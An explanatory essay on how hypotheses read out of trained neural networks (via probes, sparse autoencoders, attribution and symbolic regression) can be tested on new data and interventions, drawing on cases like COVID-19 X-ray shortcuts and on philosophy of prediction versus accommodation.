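# Testing hypotheses read out of neural networks on new data and in new experiments

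## What does it mean to test a claim read out of a network?

Scientists train neural networks on data from their own fields, such as protein sequences, gene activity in single cells, medical scans and brain recordings. They usually want predictions, but some also look inside the trained network for patterns that nobody had noticed in the data, and treat those patterns as candidate facts about nature. A candidate might be a signal in the blood that goes with a disease, or a short stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. Finding a candidate in the network does not show that it is true, so somebody has to test it, and the first difficulty is to say exactly what is being tested.

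### Networks and the ways of reading them

A neural network is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the calculation and slightly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. The examples often need no human labels. Serre and Pavlick (2025) explain in *From Prediction to Understanding* that many large models learn by predicting a hidden part of the input from the rest, such as a missing word or a masked patch of an image. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get its answers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe that method in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as a learned algorithm that transforms the data step by step into an output. The intermediate numbers at each step are the network's internal activity.

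A readout is anything an analyst extracts from this activity or from the weights, as opposed to the network's ordinary output. The simplest way to get one is with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the internal activity. An analyst might run thousands of proteins through a network, record the activity, and test whether a weighted sum of the recorded values predicts which proteins bind a metal. If it does, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to experiments in which language networks encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the network's behaviour.

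A probe also finds only what the analyst thought to look for. To find the unexpected, researchers search for features: directions or units in the internal activity that respond to a recognisable kind of input. Single units often disappoint, because one unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that gets round this by re-expressing the activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. In symbols, it approximates the activity *a* as

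*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature on the present input, and training pushes most of the *f*s to zero. The analyst then looks at the inputs that make a feature strong and gives it a name. Both steps leave room for error. The name is a guess, and the list itself is not unique: Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders gave unstable individual features, although the broader regions of activity that those features covered did recur.

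Attribution calculates how much each input or feature contributed to an output. For images, the result is commonly a heat map highlighting the influential regions. The remaining family of methods puts internal activity into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including one that converts the activity at an intermediate step into the word it makes most likely at that point, and one that fine-tunes a language model to describe another model's activity. Like a heat map, a fluent sentence produced this way is a hypothesis still to be tested, though it is easy to take for a finding.

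### Microscope AI

People hoped to learn about the world by studying neural networks before most of the tools for doing so existed. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Chris Olah, a researcher who has spent much of his career studying the insides of networks, compared a network to a telescope. We can study how a telescope works, but what it shows us about the stars is more valuable. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, described a later form of the idea, called "microscope AI", in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he posted under the username evhub. In a comment on the post, Olah credited the name to a colleague, Nick Cammarata, and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

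The motive was partly safety, since a network that people only inspect takes no actions of its own. Olah used the example of Google Translate. The ordinary product gives translations, whereas a microscope would give access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the proposal to two steps. The first is to train a predictive model on the data people want to understand, while checking that the model is not doing any optimisation of its own. The second is to work out what the model learned about the data and use that to guide human decisions. The premise is that inspecting a model teaches us about its training data as well as about the model, but it does not extend beyond that data.

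Researchers had few results at first. In a later review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan used the board game Go as a test case. Very strong Go programs were publicly available, and human players had changed their openings after studying the programs' moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking at the programs' internals. By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could list several examples, including new chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters, and previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict protein expression in immune cells.

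### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The network found X" can mean that the model contains X, that the training data contain X, or that the world is like X. A case from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much these three claims can differ.

Many groups were then training networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and inspected them with heat maps. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific publications and from web pages, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. X-ray images usually carry a small marker showing which side is left or right, and the style of this marker differed between the two collections. The heat maps often highlighted the markers.

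*The model contains it.* This claim is true, because the markers did drive the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size, repeated a thousand times, changed the odds far less.

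*The training data contain it.* This is also true, and seeing it doesn't require a network. Averaging all the images in each collection makes the difference in markers visible.

*The world is like that.* Here the claim fails. The style of a printed letter carries no news about a patient's lungs.

The readout described the network accurately, but anyone who reported it as a sign of disease would still have been mistaken.

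The difference between the first two claims also appears in the mathematics of attribution methods. One popular method uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It credits input *i* with the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed, where *S* is the set already revealed and *v* is the model's expected output given that set. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that an analyst can compute this expectation either by using the correlations between known and unknown inputs or by breaking them. They fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they broke the correlations, body mass index got zero credit, which correctly describes the model. It got some credit when they kept the correlations, because it is correlated with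 waist size and the other inputs, and this correctly describes the data.

Chen and colleagues prefer the second choice, keeping the correlations between genes, for biological discovery. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that keeping the correlations recovered more of the 40. They could check this only because they had set up the simulated response themselves. With a real drug, the right genes aren't known in advance, and a method that spreads credit among correlated genes will give some of it to genes that do nothing.

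Conversely, a model can miss something that is present in the data. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses networks trained on planetary orbits that predicted trajectories accurately, although researchers who probed them found that they had not internalised Newton's mechanics. The paper also describes an analysis of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on single-cell gene activity. Their internal patterns reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate which. Those patterns could be accurate facts about the data, but it would be an error to read them as showing how genes regulate each other in the cell.

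### A correct output is a test of something else

If a network designs a molecule that works, the result is good evidence that the network designs molecules well, but very little evidence for an analyst's account of what inside the network led to the design. It is even weaker evidence for a chemical principle that the analyst has drawn from that account.

Serre and Pavlick use the old example of Ptolemy, whose epicycles predicted the planets' motions well even though his theory of the heavens was false. Their newer example is Centaur, a model trained on hundreds of psychology experiments to predict people's choices. It beat classical cognitive models on participants it had never seen. Critics then found that in some cases it still predicted accurately without the task description, by using regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide.

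In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) imagine two networks that agree with nature on every possible input. One reaches its outputs by steps that match nature's own, the other by different steps. An analyst can describe both networks with perfect fidelity, yet one description is false as an account of nature, and the analyst can't determine which from accuracy or fidelity. Oh and Jin accept that accurate tracking is enough to justify a prediction but deny that it is enough to justify a claim about mechanism. This distinction seems right. A claim read out of a network of middling accuracy can still turn out to be true, since a proper test of the claim does not use the network at all.

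### Grades of test

An analyst can restate a readout as a hypothesis, a claim about the world that others can test without the network. Tests of that hypothesis differ in how much about them is new.

The weakest test reuses the data that suggested the hypothesis. It can catch errors in the analysis but little else, because a pattern that arose by chance in those data will still be there.

A better test is a random held-out split, in which the researcher sets aside part of the collection before training and tests on that part. DeGrave and colleagues did this, keeping all the images of any one patient on the same side of the split, and their networks scored well. But the held-out images came from the same two sources and had the same telltale markers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a model may predict well because of a real causal structure, a stable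 but unexplained correlation or an accidental regularity, and that testing on data from the same distribution may not distinguish them.

An independent cohort, a group of people or samples collected separately, removes accidents of the first collection. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. According to a 2022 review, *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, only one of 11 studies of COVID-19 on chest X-rays had tested on an independent dataset. Passing such a test doesn't settle the matter either. Patients were positioned differently in the COVID-positive and COVID-negative images in both the Valencian and the training data, so a network relying on posture would keep some of its accuracy on the new images. More cohorts may not help, as Oh and Jin explain, because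 each new one either breaks the false association, which exposes it, or preserves it, in which case the true and false explanations predict exactly the same results.

Distinguishing between rival explanations requires an observation that the existing records do not contain. Researchers can test a different consequence of the hypothesis, or measure under conditions where the explanations predict different results. Oh and Jin suggest imaging every patient on a ward, sick or healthy, in the same position. If the supposed sign of disease still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones, posture cannot be the reason.

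The strongest grade of test is a new intervention, in which researchers change the supposed cause and see whether the effect follows. For a DNA pattern that is said to control a gene, this means altering the pattern in living cells and measuring the gene's activity. To test a claim about the world, the change has to be made in the world. Swapping the markers on X-rays was also a good intervention, but it changed images fed to a network and so tested a claim about the network. Even the results of real-world interventions need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted song immediately, while permanently destroying the region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

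This ranking orders tests by which rival explanations they can exclude, not by how well they are carried out. A careless experiment on a handful of cells may provide weaker evidence than a large, well-run cohort study. Not every hypothesis needs the highest-ranked test. A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease is useful for diagnosis if it also identifies the disease in new patients, whatever causes the signal, but testing whether the signal's source drives the disease requires an intervention.

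### A source of hypotheses

Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is at first only "a source of hypotheses" about the domain the model was trained on, because the network may compute its outputs differently from the process that generated its data. Further work inside the model can test whether the network uses a piece of information, what role that information plays, and whether the finding survives retraining. This work makes the hypothesis and its predictions more specific, but it does not establish that the hypothesis is true of the world. For that, they ask for evidence independent of the interpretability analysis, such as new datasets, behavioural experiments, measurements specific to the field, or interventions.

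Hu and colleagues argue from the logic of inference and the history of neuroscience. They report no new experiment, but the X-ray and single-cell cases support their argument. Oh and Jin are stricter, holding that a readout does not even count as a candidate hypothesis until it connects with prior theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or a possible test. In practice the difference is small, since Hu and colleagues would also have no use for a readout that nobody could test. Posner and colleagues disagree more deeply. They doubt that explanations can be recovered after training at all, and want networks built from the start around reusable mechanisms. Oh and Jin answer proposals of this kind by arguing that any structure the designers build in is itself an assumption about the world and also needs outside support.

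Independence is hard to secure. Matching a feature against an existing database of protein annotations shows that the feature has a sensible meaning, but the match is not a test if the analyst used those annotations to pick or name the feature. Hu and colleagues add that the test should, where possible, also be independent of the model. A laboratory that lets the same network choose which samples to measure, or score the results, exposes the test to the network's errors. The analyst's own expectations can also bias the test. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by creating a dated record of the hypothesis and the pass rule before anyone sees the data.

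## Why should a prediction made in advance count for more than a fit found afterwards?

A dated record of a hypothesis is worth keeping only if it matters that the hypothesis came before the data. Philosophers have argued about whether it does since the 1840s. Early writers counted a consequence of a theory as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was proposed, and as an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when it accommodated it.

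Suppose an analyst is studying a network trained on protein sequences. She picks one feature and looks up the twenty proteins that activate it most strongly. All twenty bind zinc and share a short pattern of amino acids, so she labels the feature "zinc-binding pattern" and proposes that proteins with this pattern bind zinc. Her description fits all twenty proteins because she wrote it to fit them.

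### Risky predictions

In 1919 Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases, and Popper replied that he presumably now counted this one too. *Science* (Popper, 1962), a lecture printed as the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, contrasts Adler's theory with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night, and a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory.

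Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. A prediction is risky if, without the theory, we would have expected a result incompatible with it. In a footnote, he adds that people have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. The psychologist Paul Meehl later urged his own field to make numerical predictions, for reasons similar to Popper's.

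The twenty proteins posed no such risk to the analyst's description, because if they had all sat in cell membranes, she would have written "membrane protein" instead. Proteins she has not looked at could still prove her wrong, since most proteins do not bind zinc. But if she had written "involved in metal-related or structural processes", hardly any protein would count against her. Popper's complaint is therefore partly about vagueness, and making a vague claim in advance does not make it riskier.

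### Mill and Keynes on the date

William Whewell, a Victorian historian and philosopher of science, held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must be true. He compared the theorist to someone copying a long inscription whose last few letters are hidden, and argued that anyone who guesses those letters correctly must have understood the text. John Stuart Mill disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his 1843 verdict that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". He replied that a mistaken reading that made sense of all the visible letters would probably fit the hidden ones too. If light behaves like a wave in every respect known so far, it's no surprise when it does so in one more, and this does not prove that the waves travel through an ether, an idea physicists later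 gave up.

Mill assumes in his reply that there are already too many visible letters to fit by chance. An analyst who is free to choose how to describe twenty proteins can't assume this, because any twenty proteins have something in common. The American philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated the problem in 1883 with the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, but this gives no reason to expect the same of the sixth poet.

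John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921 that the rule about poets was absurd, but he thought this was because it rests on five cases and has no connection with anything else we know. He thought it would be no better if someone had guessed it before opening the dictionary, and he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before looking at the data usually have some reason for it, and Keynes thought that reason, rather than the timing, gives the hypothesis its extra weight.

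Suppose a second analyst had proposed the zinc claim before seeing the twenty proteins, because chemists know that the amino acids in the pattern can hold a metal ion. If the first analyst looks up the same chemistry, both analysts have the same claim, the same twenty proteins and the same background knowledge. It is hard to see how timing alone could make one analyst's claim better supported than the other's. Any reason to treat them differently must lie in something the reader does not know about how each claim came about.

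### Evidence that did not shape the claim

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, judged series of theories by whether each new version predicted some unexpected fact and whether observation then confirmed it. Like Popper, he counted a fact as new if nobody knew it when the theory was made. By that definition, the irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain was not new, because astronomers had known about it for decades, yet it became strong evidence for Einstein's theory. The historian Stephen Brush has argued that scientists gave even the eclipse result no extra weight for coming after the theory, though he thinks advance prediction did help Mendeleev's periodic table.

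Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed a different test, now called use-novelty, which counts evidence as new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. Worrall's later version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, separates a theory's core from the details that the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If a different experiment gives the result that the theory predicts using this wavelength, that result supports both the wave theory and the specific claim about sodium light.

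The analyst's description has the same structure. Its core is that the feature responds to one recognisable property, and the blank is which property. She used the twenty proteins to fill the blank, so they give the core little support. The core is also the doubtful part, because many units in networks respond to several unrelated things. She could test the core and her choice of property together on proteins that she had not examined and that activate the feature only moderately. To test the claim about nature, she would need other proteins with the pattern, whether or not they activate the feature.

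Measurements of those proteins could be thirty years old. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence in time affects the degree of support. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin object that use-novelty still makes evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. Worrall answers by asking whether anyone *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory, which is a question about the theory and the evidence. This works well for a wavelength calculated from a set of bands, but less well for a label written by a biologist who already knows thousands of facts about proteins, any of which may have influenced the wording without the biologist noticing.

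### Fitting the noise

Real data contain errors and accidents, and a theory overfits when it matches the data so closely that it fits some of these too. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already seen, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny, who builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the same data before building hers.

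If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's deserves no extra credit. The same holds if an outsider can score the two theories directly. One such score, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. A more flexible model fits better and pays for it through *k*. Penny's success matters when outsiders do not know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, because it is then evidence that she did not overfit.

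Readers usually can't tell how much a description in words was adjusted to fit the data. If the analyst's label grows into "binds zinc, mainly in enzymes, except near the end of the chain", each qualification works like another adjustable parameter. But nobody can count the parameters, *k*, in an English phrase, and the phrase doesn't show which alternatives she rejected. A successful prediction on new proteins provides some of the reassurance that a score penalizing extra parameters would have given.

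### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo puts the weight on the test. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis *H*:

1. *H* agrees with the data.
2. With high probability, *H* would not have passed the test so well if *H* were false.

The severity with which *H* passed is the probability in the second condition. In a pass-or-fail test, it is the chance that a false claim would fail.

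Neither condition involves time, and Mayo does not require new data in every case. In her example, someone calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores. The claim about the average is built from the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. The analyst can be just as sure that these twenty proteins bind zinc. But her data do not severely test the step from those twenty to all proteins with the pattern, because she would have found some description of the twenty to generalise, whatever was true of the rest.

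Numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose one in ten descriptions written this way is true, and a true one passes a given test 80% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a description is true once it has passed:

P(true | pass) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *f*)

where *f* is the chance that a false description passes. On a lenient test, with *f* at 50%, the answer is 0.08 / 0.53, or about 15%. The pass has barely moved the starting figure of 10%. On a strict test, with *f* at 5%, it is 0.08 / 0.125, or 64%. The date appears nowhere in the formula, as Keynes would have expected.

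Suppose the analyst puts one description through twenty independent strict tests and reports only the best result. A false description fails all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. (The match with the earlier 64% is a coincidence.) A true description is almost certain to pass at least one. A reader who knows that she picked the best of twenty should therefore put the probability that the description is true at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64), or about 15%, the same as after a pass on the lenient test.

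| What the reader learns | Chance a false claim does this | Severity | Probability the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed one lenient test | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| It passed one strict test | 5% | 95% | 64% |
| It passed at least one of twenty strict tests | 64% | 36% | 15% |

If she had published all twenty results, readers could have seen from the one pass and nineteen failures that the description was almost certainly false, since a true description should pass about sixteen of the tests.

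Mayo and her Bayesian opponents disagree about how general this lesson is. Many Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival. For a pass on one strict test, the Bayes factor is 0.8 / 0.05, or 16. Mayo objects that it stays the same whether a researcher named the hypothesis in advance or constructed it to fit the data. She cites the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who accepted that naming the hypothesis in advance is therefore irrelevant, as Keynes had held.

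A Bayesian can reply that the search belongs in the calculation. The third row of the table includes it, and the result supports the same warning as Mayo's severity. When the analyst has searched through descriptions instead of tests, she makes the correction in the starting probability. If only one in a thousand of the descriptions she might have written is true, the one she chose is still less than 2% likely to be true after passing a strict test. However, nobody knows the right starting probability for a phrase chosen after looking at twenty proteins. Severity doesn't require one, but for the same reason it can't give the probability that the claim is true, which is below 2% in this example even though the description passed with 95% severity.

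### What the date adds

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher seems to support giving more weight to predictions made in advance. One person watches 99 coin flips, which look random, and then predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person about the last flip. Maher argues that 99 correct guesses are so unlikely by luck that the second person probably has a reliable method, while the first has given no sign of one. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people will then expect the alternation to continue, and the advantage of having predicted it nearly disappears.

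The date therefore matters most when the claim itself gives the reader little basis for judging it. If the analyst's twenty proteins share one plain pattern that any biologist would name the same way, it makes little difference when she named it. A label full of exceptions is more like the irregular coin flips, so its date matters more. Predictive success can also support the method behind a claim. Roger White argues that even a well-informed observer can't see exactly how reliable a way of choosing theories is, so each success adds evidence about it. If an analyst labels a hundred features and eighty of the labels hold up on new proteins, she has some reason to trust her next label. She wouldn't have that reason if she had checked the labels only against the examples that suggested them.

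*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that a fit found afterwards has an advantage too, because researchers are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data they accommodated than data they predicted. Somebody who measured zinc binding years before the analyst had a theory could not have biased the measurements towards it. The analyst therefore has good reason to use old records she did not consult, or to have new measurements made by people who do not know which result she expects.

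An early date is evidence about how the analyst chose the claim and the test, but Mill and Keynes were right that the date itself adds nothing to the support a given result lends to a given claim. A reader usually can't find out how many descriptions the analyst discarded, or how many reasonable ways of analysing the data (the "forking paths") she tried, before one worked. If her choices are dated before the results were available, she can't have used those results to make them. A complete log of every description and test would serve much the same purpose, and such a log is feasible when a program writes the descriptions. Neither a log nor an early date improves the test itself. A false description that passes a lenient test half the time will pass just as often if the analyst registers it in advance.

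## How is a readout turned into a prediction that could fail?

A label such as "zinc-binding pattern" does not tell anyone what to measure, in which proteins, or what result would prove it wrong. Whoever tests the label has to make those choices, and it is easy to make them in a way that lets almost any claim pass. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Describe what activates the feature.
2. Check the description on fresh inputs, including some on which the feature should stay silent.
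3. Choose something to measure that does not depend on the network.
4. Name the population and the instrument.
5. State the direction and size of the expected effect, and the range of results that would agree with it.
6. Choose a comparator, a rival source of predictions that faces the same test.
7. Write down the result that would count as failure.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the network. The claim about the world begins at step 3.

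### Describing the feature

Analysts now often have a language model write the description. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed a language model ten phrases that activated a feature and ten that did not, and asked it to label what the activating phrases shared. When the non-activating phrases are random, a label can be too broad and still separate the two sets. If the feature responds to dogs, for example, "animals" will probably work as well as "dogs". Texts that activate the feature weakly are harder to separate from those that activate it strongly, so using them as the contrast tends to produce a more precise label.

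A plausible description of what a unit responds to can be wrong, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of units in image classifiers on new pictures. It uses an image generator to make pictures from each candidate description, then measures how often they strongly activate the unit. For one unit, the pictures that activated it most had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". New pictures of curly coats strongly activated the unit 98% of the time, compared with 26% for beards. In a larger network, the average rate was between 45% and 58% for descriptions from earlier methods and about 86% for those from the new method. Part of this gain probably comes from discarding descriptions that fail the test.

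The check covers only half of what a description implies. A unit that responds to curly coats may also respond to woollen carpets, which testing it only on dog pictures would not reveal. The analyst also needs to test inputs that do not fit the description, to find out how often the description applies when the unit is active.

### HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that turns features into hypotheses and tests them on held-out data. It works on texts that come with an outcome, such as headlines with click rates. An existing language model converts each text into 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder re-expresses these as features. A regression then selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome. For each selected feature, a language model proposes three labels based on texts that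 activate the feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly. The program keeps the label that best separates the two groups.

The remaining steps do not use the features. A second language model reads every held-out text and records whether each label applies. The researchers then regress the outcome on all 20 labels together and count a label as a success if its coefficient differs from zero with a p-value below 0.0025. This threshold is the usual 0.05 divided by 20, to account for the number of labels tested.

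A short theorem explains why this procedure might work. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let the separation *S* be the difference between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent. Then

*S*(label) ≥ *S*(feature) − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly the label matches the feature. For a feature that is rarely active, *δ* is close to one minus the lower of two rates: how often the feature is active when the label applies, and how often the label applies when the feature is active. If both rates are 0.84, which is near the average agreement that Movva and colleagues report, a label can lose about 0.16 of the feature's separation. Of the 15 labels that succeeded on headlines, only one had a separation above 0.16. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for predictive features with accurate labels, but it guarantees little about any particular label, and the held-out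 test is still necessary.

The researchers ran the method on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. It produced 60 labels, and 45 succeeded. Three rival methods had 24, 23 and 20 successful labels. When the researchers left out the autoencoder and labelled the original 1,536 numbers directly, 30 labels succeeded. The method also found patterns in the speeches that earlier work had missed. A longer run produced 33 successful labels, and 28 of them still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases already known to mark one party or the other.

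These are real tests on new texts, and the rivals' scores show that it was possible to fail. (Some failures may reflect overlap between labels, since two labels with the same meaning compete in the regression.) But the successful claims are narrower than their labels suggest, because the labels leave out the population for which they were true. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party handles much of the scheduling, so the phrase might well indicate a Democrat in a Congress with a Democratic majority.

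The test also doesn't account for the size of the effect, because it checks only whether the coefficient differs from zero. The label "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed with a separation of 0.01, meaning the share of Republican speakers was almost the same with and without the label.

### Why a direction is not enough

With enough data, nearly every correlation differs detectably from zero. In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high-school seniors, and Paul Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the answers, including birth order, religion and father's occupation. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) reports that all 105 pairings were statistically significant. For instance, 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. These were real differences with complex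 causes, not sampling error, and Meehl called this background of correlation the "crud factor".

*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) describes a thought experiment in which a theory is paired with an experiment at random, and chance decides which of two groups the theory "predicts" will score higher. The groups almost always differ somewhat, so a large enough study will find a difference, and half the time it will lie in the predicted direction. Better instruments and bigger samples therefore raise a worthless theory's chance of passing towards one half. In physics, the same improvements make the test harder to pass, because the theory predicts a specific value and a more precise measurement can detect smaller departures from it.

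Meehl later calculated the chance for a study of ordinary size, with two groups of 37 people, assuming that two randomly chosen traits have a correlation of 0.30. Such a study detects the difference about 64% of the time. Half of the detected differences lie in the predicted direction, so a theory with no truth in it passes about one time in three, not the one time in twenty that readers might expect from the 5% significance level.

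Meehl aimed the argument mainly at correlational studies in psychology, and thought it weaker for experiments that assign subjects at random. He suspected the same was true in biology. Many tests of readouts use correlational data from patient records or existing databases, so the argument keeps most of its force for them. For example, a prediction that a feature is associated with a disease could pass because both are associated with age.

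The remedy is to predict the size of the effect, though Meehl did not insist on an exact value. A theorist might predict a correlation of at least 0.35 and accept anything lower as a refutation, which excludes most of the background correlations Meehl called crud. An exact value would be too strict for most readouts, because a very large study would lead to the rejection of a hypothesis that was wrong only in the second decimal place. The study also has to be big enough to detect an effect of the predicted size. Meehl compared a study with a 60% chance of detecting it to a chemist testing for acid with a jar of papers, 40% of which give the wrong result.

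### Reading an equation out of a network

An equation takes step 5 further than a label can, because it predicts a number for every new case. Symbolic regression searches for such equations by combining variables and operations into candidate formulas and keeping those that are both short and accurate. The search becomes impractical when there are many variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to break the problem into smaller ones. If two unknown functions each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for each separately means considering two billion formulas.

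The model is a graph network, which treats particles as points joined by links. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of linked particles. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second part converts the total into a prediction of the particle's acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration.

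Nobody tells the network that messages are forces, but there is an argument that they should resemble them. Call the second part *g*, the messages *m* and the forces *F*, and ignore mass. If the network is right for any number of particles, then *g*(*m*₁) = *F*₁ when there is one neighbour, and with two neighbours

*g*(*m*₁ + *m*₂) = *F*₁ + *F*₂ = *g*(*m*₁) + *g*(*m*₂)

So *g* must be linear. If a message also has only as many numbers as a force has dimensions, the messages must be the forces, perhaps rotated or stretched. The researchers therefore kept messages small, either by fixing their length or by penalising large values during training.

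They then recorded messages for many pairs of particles and ran symbolic regression on the component that varied most. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions it gave, after rounding,

message ≈ (0.60 Δ*x* + 1.37 Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*)

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the separations and *r* is the distance. This describes a force proportional to *r* − 1, the law that the researchers had put into the simulation. The method did not always succeed. For charged particles in two dimensions, the true forces explained 95% of the variation in messages of fixed length but only 0.4% in messages kept small by a penalty. Yet the two networks predicted accelerations about equally well, so good predictions were no guarantee of a readable force.

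Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer they did not know. They took a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, or clumps of dark matter, and trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each one. The extracted equation was

excess density = *C*₁ + *e* / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*), with *e* = Σ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*d*ⱼ)^*C*₇)

where *M* is the halo's own mass, *M*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the *C*s are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To see how it did outside the training range, the researchers removed the fifth of halos with an excess density above 1 and repeated the whole procedure. The same form of equation came out, and they fitted its constants to the remaining halos only.

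| | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the denser halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted equation | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The equation was less accurate than the network within the training range and much more accurate beyond it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already seen the equation's form emerge from the full data, including the dense halos, and all the halos came from one simulation. Data from other simulations would be a better test, and telescope data would be better still.

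Later work suggests that the structure built into the network matters a lot. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their larger moons to recover both Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of these bodies. Their network had Newton's second and third laws built in. They held back three more years of data but used them to decide when to stop training, so those years were not a fully independent test. The orbit-predicting networks mentioned earlier lacked this structure and had not learned Newton's mechanics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a network to predict forces and ran symbolic regression on the results. They got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data they used.

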